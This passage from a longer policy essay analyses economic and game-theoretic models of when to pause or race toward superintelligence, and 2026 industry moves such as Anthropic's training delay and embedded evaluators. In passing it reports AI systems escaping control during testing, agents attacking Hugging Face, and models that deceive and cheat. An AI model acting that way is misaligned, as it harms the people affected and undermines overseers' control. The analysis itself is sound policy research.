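Nobody faces that choice, however, because it is also possible to wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's next model therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion each year. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these best waiting times, without any discounting of the future:

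| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if it raises the chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion than the share of people who would die in the meantime. For people with 40 years of life left, Bostrom takes that share to be 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, a year. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth in the first year, the chance of survival rises from 80 to 82 per cent, a proportional gain of 2.5 per cent. This gain only matches the share who would die, so the best wait in this case is short. Slow safety progress also favours an early launch, because waiting then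 reduces the risk only slightly.

An annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away. Bostrom's model spreads deaths evenly over time, and so puts the death rate for the next few years at more than three times its actual level. Using 1 per cent instead, to allow for people ageing during the delay, lengthens the best delay in the example above from eight months to more than eight years.

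Discounting future years of life also lengthens the best wait before launching superintelligence in some cases. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the prospect of living for centuries counts for much less, while the danger of dying at the launch counts almost in full. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Discounting can have the opposite effect if life after superintelligence would be far better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

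Bostrom favours a late and fairly short pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then experiment on that system instead of on weaker predecessors. After a year or so, the easy discoveries would run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then hold it back for some months or a few years while developers test it. They would launch early if it kept passing and wait longer if it kept failing. He adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

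This plan depends on a finished but undeployed system being safe to keep. Katzke and Futerman worried that control methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on stronger ones, and a system that escaped during testing would be loose before anyone had approved its launch. Bostrom's models treat the launch as the dangerous moment, although he acknowledges that deployment may be gradual in practice.

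### Who loses by waiting, and who decides

Delaying AI would postpone most of its benefits rather than destroy them, as extinction would. Cures that arrive in 2045 instead of 2035 would still help everyone alive in 2045 and everyone born later. But they would come too late for hundreds of millions of people who die in between, and helping others later does not compensate those people.

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that this leaves out all future generations, whose interests Bostrom did much to bring to attention. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be best for humanity over the long run if they made extinction less likely. He does not withdraw that argument in his 2026 paper, but leaves future generations for later work and warns that readers would need to consider other factors before deciding what is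 best overall. His waiting times are therefore not a recommendation, though people who want to go faster could easily quote them as one.

In Jones's model, which counts future people, waiting sacrifices fairly little welfare. Suppose *γ* is 2 and AI brings 10 per cent growth and doubles lifespans. Adopting a perfectly safe AI one year later than possible, with growth and mortality at their usual rates in the meantime, would lose about 0.6 per cent of total welfare. Launching at once with a 0.6 per cent chance of extinction would be equally bad. A ten-year delay is about as bad as a 6 per cent chance of extinction, so a decade of safety work would be worth the wait if it reduced the risk from 10 per cent to 4, but not if it reduced it from 10 to 8. If AI does not lengthen lives, a ten-year delay is only about as bad as a 1.6 per cent risk.

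Growiec and Prettner's results support the same conclusion even with a risk aversion of 1, the value in their main examples at which people are most willing to gamble. With 30 per cent growth, their planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. An economy growing that fast becomes eight times as large in seven or eight years, so delaying the boom by that long would be a smaller sacrifice than the planner is willing to make.

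Jones says it may be best to delay AI until further safety work no longer reduces the risk, and that his calculations would apply from then on. Houlden (2024) extended the model from *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he reported that a pause can be the best choice under some assumptions. The decision whether to delay depends mostly on how much safer a year of work would make AI, which none of these models can estimate.

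Caring more about the future can lower or raise the risk of extinction worth accepting. Jones finds that if society discounts the future much less, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with *γ* at 2, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. But if AI also doubles lifespans, discounting less raises the limit from 30 to 91 per cent, because fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and a planner who counts everyone equally values that growth enormously. In a simpler version where the number of births stays constant and lifespans double, the limit is 50 per cent. Many people would reject such gambles whatever the calculations showed. Jones's model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He notes that people often feel extinction is worse, which would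 lower all the limits.

Most of the people who would bear the risk are also not the ones who decide to take it. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and chief executives to make the decision, and think these people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for danger. Such leaders may also feel that competition leaves them no choice. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors, even if they value their own survival, should be willing to take larger risks than the few per cent that could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole.

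Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he doubts they would get it. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He may well be right, and it would be presumptuous to overrule them with a calculation. But a delay also imposes a loss on people without their consent. Somebody with a fatal illness might prefer a dangerous launch this year to a safe one in ten years, and a healthy majority could vote to deny them that chance.

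Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want AI early than those who are young and comfortable, and that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date. This is a serious reply to the view that caution is always the humane choice. But it assumes that the therapies would reach poor and sick people soon after the launch. If only rich countries could afford a medicine for the first twenty years, most of those people would face the danger from AI without getting the cure.

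Even Bostrom's plan would need some cooperation between rivals. A company or state that held back a finished system for a year of tests would lose a year to any rival that did not. He thinks such a pause would be easier to influence than the years of development before it, because it may come down to a deliberate choice by a few leaders. They would make that choice when the system was ready to use and its commercial and military value was obvious to everyone.

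## What decides whether a state gains by pausing

The three views of AI rivalry disagree partly about quantities, such as how much the winner would gain and how bad a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues combine these quantities in one formula in a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. The formula shows how large each quantity would have to be for a state to do better by pausing, but not how large each one is.

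In the model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. One of them then builds it. The result for each state is a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe that ruins both. Five quantities matter:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 between equals.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much better off the winner is than the loser if there is no catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1.
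- Uncertainty, *σ*, determines how easily luck can outweigh a lead.
- The safety level, *s*, is the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which leaves a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be, measured against a safe win. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states.

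If a state's own safety level is *s* and its rival's is *r*, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*].

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/*σ*)). Safety work slows development, so a state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 on its rival. If the two states start level and *σ* is 0.1, being the only one to race raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

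### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Each state has two thresholds for *C*. Above its cooperation threshold, it does better by pausing if its rival pauses too:

*C* = [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Above its unilateral threshold, it does better by pausing even if its rival races:

*C* = [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (*e*^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *B* is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, or 1.5 if *σ* is 0.1. Roussel and colleagues plot the thresholds as curves, so we calculated the numbers below from their formulas.

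For equal rivals with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the cooperation threshold is (1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59. The unilateral threshold is (0.85/0.15) × 3.482 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.86. These are one state's expected payoffs at four values of *C*:

| *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
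| **2.5** | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.05 | −0.12 | Depends on trust |
| **5** | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Depends on trust |
| **10** | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

Supporters of racing believe states are in the top row, which is a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman believe they are in the middle rows, which are trust dilemmas. When *C* is 2.5, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 61 per cent likely to pause. The threshold falls to 20 per cent when *C* is 5.

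Since *W* is 1 and defeat is worth 0, a *C* of 1.59 means that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.59 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. Someone who considers extinction far worse than foreign rule would set *C* well above 1.59, while someone who would rather die than live under the rival would set it below 0.

Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or luck matters more:

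| Equal rivals | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ***W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1** | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| ***W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1** | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| ***W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2** | 0.76 | 2.16 |

In Roussel and colleagues' formula, *σ* measures how unpredictable the winner is, and therefore how little a state gains by cutting corners. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula somebody always succeeds, however high *σ* is.

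The unilateral threshold exists only because Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on the winner's conduct alone. Under this assumption, a state that pauses and still wins prevents a catastrophe. This overstates the benefit of pausing because, as they acknowledge, a loser could carry on and build a dangerous system of its own. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues has no such threshold, because it assumes that one reckless country is as dangerous as two.

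### What a larger prize changes

*C* is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, so it falls as AI's benefits grow. Suppose a catastrophe is 2.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the value of a safe win doubles and the catastrophe stays just as bad, *C* falls to 1.25. Equal rivals can then no longer sustain a mutual pause, which requires a *C* of about 1.59. Greater optimism about AI's benefits can therefore cause a race even between states that fear a loss of control as much as before.

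That calculation assumes that the winner keeps all the extra benefit. If the extra benefit is a cancer treatment that also reaches the loser's hospitals, a safe win is worth 2 and a safe loss 1. In the model's units, *W* falls to 0.5 and *C* to 1.25, the cooperation threshold drops to about 0.3, and a mutual pause remains stable. In this model, benefits that spread across borders are therefore a much weaker reason to race than military or commercial dominance.

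People who want the benefits of superintelligence soon would object that the model doesn't account for delay. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and the value of winning isn't reduced for the years spent waiting. A mutual pause in the model is therefore closer to careful development by both sides than to a world without superintelligence.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, instead assumes that if both sides pause, nobody builds the AI and nothing changes. If catastrophe is *d* times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is then stable when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + *d*). That threshold is 10 per cent if *d* is 9 and 50 per cent if *d* is 1. At the 15 per cent risk used by Roussel and colleagues, *d* has to be above about 5.7. The comparison with 1.59 is rough because the post measures gains and losses relative to the present situation,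 not to defeat, but a pause is clearly harder to sustain when it means giving up the prize.

The post also differs from the model by Roussel and colleagues on the fear of coming second. In the post, nobody builds superintelligence during a mutual pause, so nobody can lose, and the severity of defeat does not affect whether the pause is stable. In the model, the severity of defeat has a large effect because someone will still win later. The model's assumption is more realistic. Most proposals, including the *Statement on Superintelligence*, would lift the prohibition once certain conditions were met, so governments would still worry about who came first.

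### When one state is ahead

A lead makes the two states' interests differ. With a gap of 0.2, *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. These are the results:

| *C* | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 1.35** | Races | Races |
| **1.35 to 3.56** | Pauses | Races |
| **Above 3.56** | Pauses | Pauses |

At a *C* of 2.5, if the follower races, the leader expects a payoff of 0.48 by pausing and 0.37 by racing. If the leader pauses, the follower expects 0.18 by racing and 0.12 by pausing, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader therefore pauses while the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. They call the other outcomes Preemption if both race, Safe Harmony if both pause without needing reassurance, and Trust if either mutual pausing or mutual racing would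 be stable.

Trust can decide the outcome only between fairly close rivals. The follower's cooperation threshold equals the leader's unilateral threshold when the gap between the states is 0.15 + *σ* log *s*, or about 0.13 in this example. With a larger gap, promises would not change what the states do at any value of *C*. Nobody has measured the American lead over China in the model's units, so it is unclear whether that lead exceeds 0.13.

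The leader could instead make defeat less harmful. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower's cooperation threshold falls from 3.56 to about 2.19, and both states pause when *C* is 2.5. A leader might do this with a credible version of Aschenbrenner's offer to share AI's benefits and not interfere. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe, has a similar result. When rivals are only moderately hostile, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

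The two analyses differ on very weak followers. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that they hold back too, while in the model by Roussel and colleagues a larger gap makes the follower more willing to race. But its racing does less harm because it rarely wins. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the chance of catastrophe falls from 5.7 per cent with a gap of 0.2 to 0.4 per cent with a gap of 0.5.

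An experiment offers limited evidence about how people behave when they are ahead or behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned the player more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Players who were behind took more risks than those ahead, much like the follower in the model. They were also more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so.

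These findings come from exploratory analysis, after the tests that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance found no effect. In particular, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how people would act if their carelessness could ruin both players.

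### Knowing how far ahead the rival is

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the gap, but real governments may have to guess. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether it would be safer if they knew. It extends the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the team with the highest score always wins, by making the better performer only more likely to win. The parameter *m*, called decisiveness, measures how much more likely, and corresponds to 1/*σ* in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

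Information about a rival can reduce or increase the danger. Two states compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge as long as *m* is below about 6. Above that, a small advantage is so likely to decide the race that close rivals take larger risks, and public knowledge becomes more dangerous. A *σ* of 0.2 corresponds to an *m* of 5 and a *σ* of 0.1 to an *m* of 10, so the cases Roussel and colleagues plot lie on both sides of this threshold. Other assumptions would move the threshold. Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat disaster as worth 0, so it can never be worse than total defeat.

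They illustrate the argument with historical cases:

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missile race: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | States in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet progress in 1957, hoping the US would give way. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US raced to catch up. By 1961 the US had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows how false information can start a race, but it supports only part of the model because the evidence covers how many missiles each side built, not whether engineers neglected safety.

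Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as researchers solve the basic problems, as happened with the atomic bomb. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would help most early in the race and could become dangerous near the end. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

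### Where the simplifications matter most

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent risk themselves, basing it on surveys of AI researchers. In one set of surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The model depends on how much safer AI would be if states paused, but none of the surveys covered this. Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes the risk completely.

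They also use the same number for the risk that a racing state takes and the speed that it gains. Changing that number moves the two thresholds in opposite directions for equal rivals with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1:

| Risk when racing | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| **15%** | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| **30%** | 0.58 | 21.27 |

A mutual pause is easier to sustain in a more dangerous race, but pausing alone is much harder for a state because its rival also gains more speed. The added danger might not make pausing alone harder if recklessness saved less time than it does in the model.

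The one-move model also leaves out how the danger develops over time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies companies that can keep advancing a dangerous technology or stop. In a version of its model where the danger continues after they stop, a severe but constant risk does not end the race, because stopping would not remove it. Raising the risk by the same amount at every stage even prolongs the race, since companies have less left to lose. They stop only if going further would make the danger grow fast enough. A government that already considers catastrophe likely could therefore have less reason to pause than the one-move model suggests.

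Roussel and colleagues consider a two-player model a reasonable simplification because computing power and talent are so concentrated, but they expect that additional players would make pausing harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two players but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be in the race too.

The model also uses the same *C* for both states, although governments disagree about the danger. Suppose two equal rivals put *C* at 5 and 1, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1. The unworried state races whatever the other does. The worried state would join a mutual pause, but its *C* of 5 is below its unilateral threshold of 8.86, so it races too. Between equals, one government that dismisses the danger can be enough to start a race. Similarly, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if democracies mind disasters more than autocracies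 do, a democracy chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy.

Roussel and colleagues think growing concern about AI may have brought a stable pause closer than people commonly assume. Their examples of government action date mostly from 2023 and 2024, before the US and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the *Statement on Superintelligence* and campaigns for a prohibition. These ties don't affect the algebra, which anyone can check, but they are a reason to be cautious about the authors' reading of public and official opinion. *The Selfish Moratorium*, their popular account, treats whether the conditions for a pause currently hold as a separate question.

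The model's least realistic assumption may be that a state acts as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party also has to win elections, which gives it reasons to favour short-term results over the country's long-term interest. Companies also control much of the decision to race or pause. Even if a government put *C* above every threshold in the model, it could still have to persuade or force its developers to stop.

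## Whether competing companies can slow down together

A government would not have to force its AI developers to slow down if they had good reasons of their own to be careful, as companies in other industries usually do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines where those reasons come from and why they may be too weak in AI.

### What normally makes products safe

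As the example of drug companies showed, regulators and courts can make carelessness expensive. Customers do too when they pay less for a product they know to be dangerous. Even a company that cares only about profit therefore spends money on safety.

These pressures work only if somebody can judge the danger and make the company pay for it. Askell and colleagues give several reasons, besides externalities, why this may fail in AI:

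- Customers cannot inspect a complex model. They could wait to see which products cause accidents, but the first accident might be irreversible.
- Developers and regulators may misjudge the danger too, since neural networks are hard to interpret. An overconfident company will spend too little on safety without meaning to.
- A disaster could cost more than the developer or its insurer could ever pay, and the developer has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.
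- Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, and companies that dislike one country's rules can move to another.
- A sudden breakthrough could put one company so far ahead that it no longer had to worry about its customers, and courts would act too late.

Competition pushes companies to test less, because each one that cuts back on testing gives its rivals a reason to do the same. In the worst case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth it.

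Askell and colleagues do not claim that this has to happen. They assume that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they admit that latecomers often do better because they can use the leader's research. The competition may also have no endpoint. Companies that expect to deal with each other for years can build trust and retaliate against carelessness, which is much harder if a single breakthrough settles the competition.

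A company is more likely to be careful, in the expectation that others will be careful too, under five conditions:

- High trust: it thinks the others will probably be careful.
- Shared upside: it gains a lot if everyone is careful.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it alone is careful.
- Low advantage: it gains little if it alone is careless.
- Shared downside: it suffers badly if everyone is careless.

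The first condition is the probability *p* in the trust dilemma above, and the others are its four payoffs. Small changes can matter. If a company that holds back alone gets 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because loyal customers stay with it, it needs to be only one-third sure, rather than one-half, that its rival will hold back too.

Askell and colleagues suggest bringing these conditions about through joint safety research, more openness to outsiders, rewards for high standards and better information about the risks. They also mention two American attempts at self-regulation. The nuclear power industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

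All three authors worked at OpenAI, which had promised in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This unusual promise would reduce the leader's exposure to competition, but OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough.

### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

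In September 2026 Fudenberg and Koh asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them do so. Their model has these parts:

- Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability grows at that speed.
- A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.
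- There is no risk as long as neither company's capability is above the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, *λ*. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good.
- A company's profit is *e*^(*αA* − *βB*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* its rival's. Its own progress raises profit at the rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both earn more when they advance together.
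- Companies discount future profit at a rate *r*, which is larger than *α* − *β*.

The hazard can rise as capability gets further ahead of safety, but in the simplest case it stays constant above the threshold. Suppose both companies start exactly at the threshold, with current profit counted as 1.

If both pace themselves, they advance at speed *g* and never cross the threshold. Their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*), so each company is worth

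1/[*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)].

If both race, their profits grow at the full rate *α* − *β*, but the chance that a disaster will end them has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Each company is worth

1/[*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*].

Pacing is worth more if its denominator is smaller, which means that

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both companies give up by slowing down. If the hazard exceeds this lost growth, they prefer pacing no matter how patient they are.

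If *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, and the companies prefer it to racing only if the hazard is above 0.5. If the hazard is 0.7, racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.7), or about 0.37, so both companies would rather pace. If it is 0.4, racing is worth about 0.42, and they would rather race even if they trusted each other completely.

This condition is hard to meet in a fast-growing industry. If slowing down reduced each company's profit growth by 20 percentage points a year, both would want to do it only if racing carried a hazard above 0.2, or about an 18 per cent chance of disaster each year. The public would probably want them to slow down at a far lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, and note that companies that also cared about harm to others would slow down sooner.

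### Preferring to slow down is not enough

As in the trust dilemma, two companies can both prefer pacing and still race. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A company with the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may slow down or pause to let it. Once they are level and at the threshold, both advance at speed *g*. With a constant hazard, there are three regions:

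| Hazard | Which strategies are equilibria | With the numbers above |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The upper limit is higher because a company loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. A company that slows down alone gives up the growth its own progress would have brought, (1 − *g*)*α*, and its rival's progress still harms it. If the rival slows down too, the company avoids (1 − *g*)*β* of that harm.

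A company can make the world safer by slowing down alone only while it is ahead of its rival. If the two are level, the rival crosses the threshold first and the danger is the same. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle region, a leader faces a rival that will never slow down. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448 to the leader, while pacing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396, so the leader races. If it expected the rival to start pacing after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to lasting safety.

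In the middle region, the threat to race forever can also sustain pacing, as it can between states in the RAND model. Faster safety research helps too, because companies then give up less growth by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4.

The model is less encouraging if capability is already well above the threshold, because companies that wait for safety to catch up still face the danger and give up growth in the meantime. With a constant hazard of 0.7, two equally advanced companies would wait only if safety caught up in less than about 0.07 units of time, during which racing would have raised their profits by about 7 per cent. They would have more reason to wait if the hazard rose with the gap between capability and safety, because racing would then keep adding to the danger.

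### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far, each company could see what the other was doing. But companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. A company that secretly starts racing gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

With the same values of *α*, *β*, *r* and *g*, their formulas give these results:

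| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 0.40 | 0.42 | None |
| **0.6** | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| **0.7** | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| **0.9** | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| **1.1** | 0.40 | 0.32 | Any |

During a delay of 0.2, a racing company can raise its profit by nearly half if its rival does not respond. At a hazard of 0.7, a longer delay makes cheating worthwhile, although both companies would still be better off if both paced.

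Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They can shorten the delay before rivals discover a secret acceleration, but only if rivals learn what the evaluators find. Reporting only to the company's own board would not give rivals the warning they need to respond.

The model also assumes that systems are harmless until a company deploys them. That assumption is hard to accept after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The agents ran on an unreleased research model, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. If internal systems are dangerous too, a company that hides its progress conceals some of the risk as well as its cheating.

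### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic weakened its own commitment to pause in February 2026. Under its revised safety policy, it will delay a potentially catastrophic system only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Foxxe Labs quotes this condition in *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount, While Cross-Industry Collaboration Advances* and attributes the change to competitive pressure. The condition closely matches what Fudenberg and Koh's model implies for a company that expects its rivals to race, since pausing without a lead would cost it money and make nobody safer. But it also makes Anthropic's promise weakest when the race is closest, which is when companies have the most reason to neglect safety.

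*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes Amodei, who wrote in October that the company had kept its Mythos model from release between February and June that year and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that holds back a release gives up revenue, but it slows development only if it also stops using the model to build the next one.

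In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", though their employers had not signed anything. The employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. People in the model's middle region would describe their situation in roughly the same way.

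Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the idea on 12 September. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how to control stronger ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how they go wrong. He believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, and gives two reasons for urgency: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He proposes three steps:

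1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

His competitors answered the same day. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as promising to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk as writing "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. Altman's reply was the most substantial because outsiders could later check whether he kept his promise. None of the three replies quoted there named a speed limit, so on pace the companies still agreed only that some slowing would be good.

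The companies kept releasing new products. In the second week of October alone, Anthropic released a cheaper model, OpenAI began introducing a new ChatGPT interface, and Google announced an AI agent for office work. These releases are only weak evidence that the companies were insincere, because Amodei had said that pacing would not mean halting technical progress, and a company can keep selling its existing models while developing new ones more slowly. But outsiders can see only the products, not how fast the companies are developing new models.

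### A six-week delay

On 30 November, the head of Anthropic went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describing steps that the company was taking alone. It had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

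After training any model that advanced the frontier, the company would also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. It could still use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

These steps set Anthropic back, but it is hard to tell by how much. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original date, and that only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough and what counts as safety research rather than capability research. The company had also listed the delay among the risks to investors in its October prospectus for its stock market listing, warning that safety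 measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

The prospectus is a good reason to believe in the delay, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, because false statements in it can bring legal penalties. But it also makes the timing of the essay look less noble. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November and rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. An index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

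In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a profit-maximising company that is level with its rivals would not slow down alone. Anthropic may have thought it was ahead, valued safety for its own sake, or expected to gain from being known as careful. Amodei emphasises the last possibility, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees say they joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

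This is the same market pressure that Askell and colleagues describe, but from employees instead of customers. It plausibly works for practices that are visible and not too burdensome. It is less likely to make a rival delay its best model, and Amodei concedes that the method works best for a leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

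Leaders of other companies made statements the same day. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, reports that Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Many OpenAI and Anthropic employees reportedly believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

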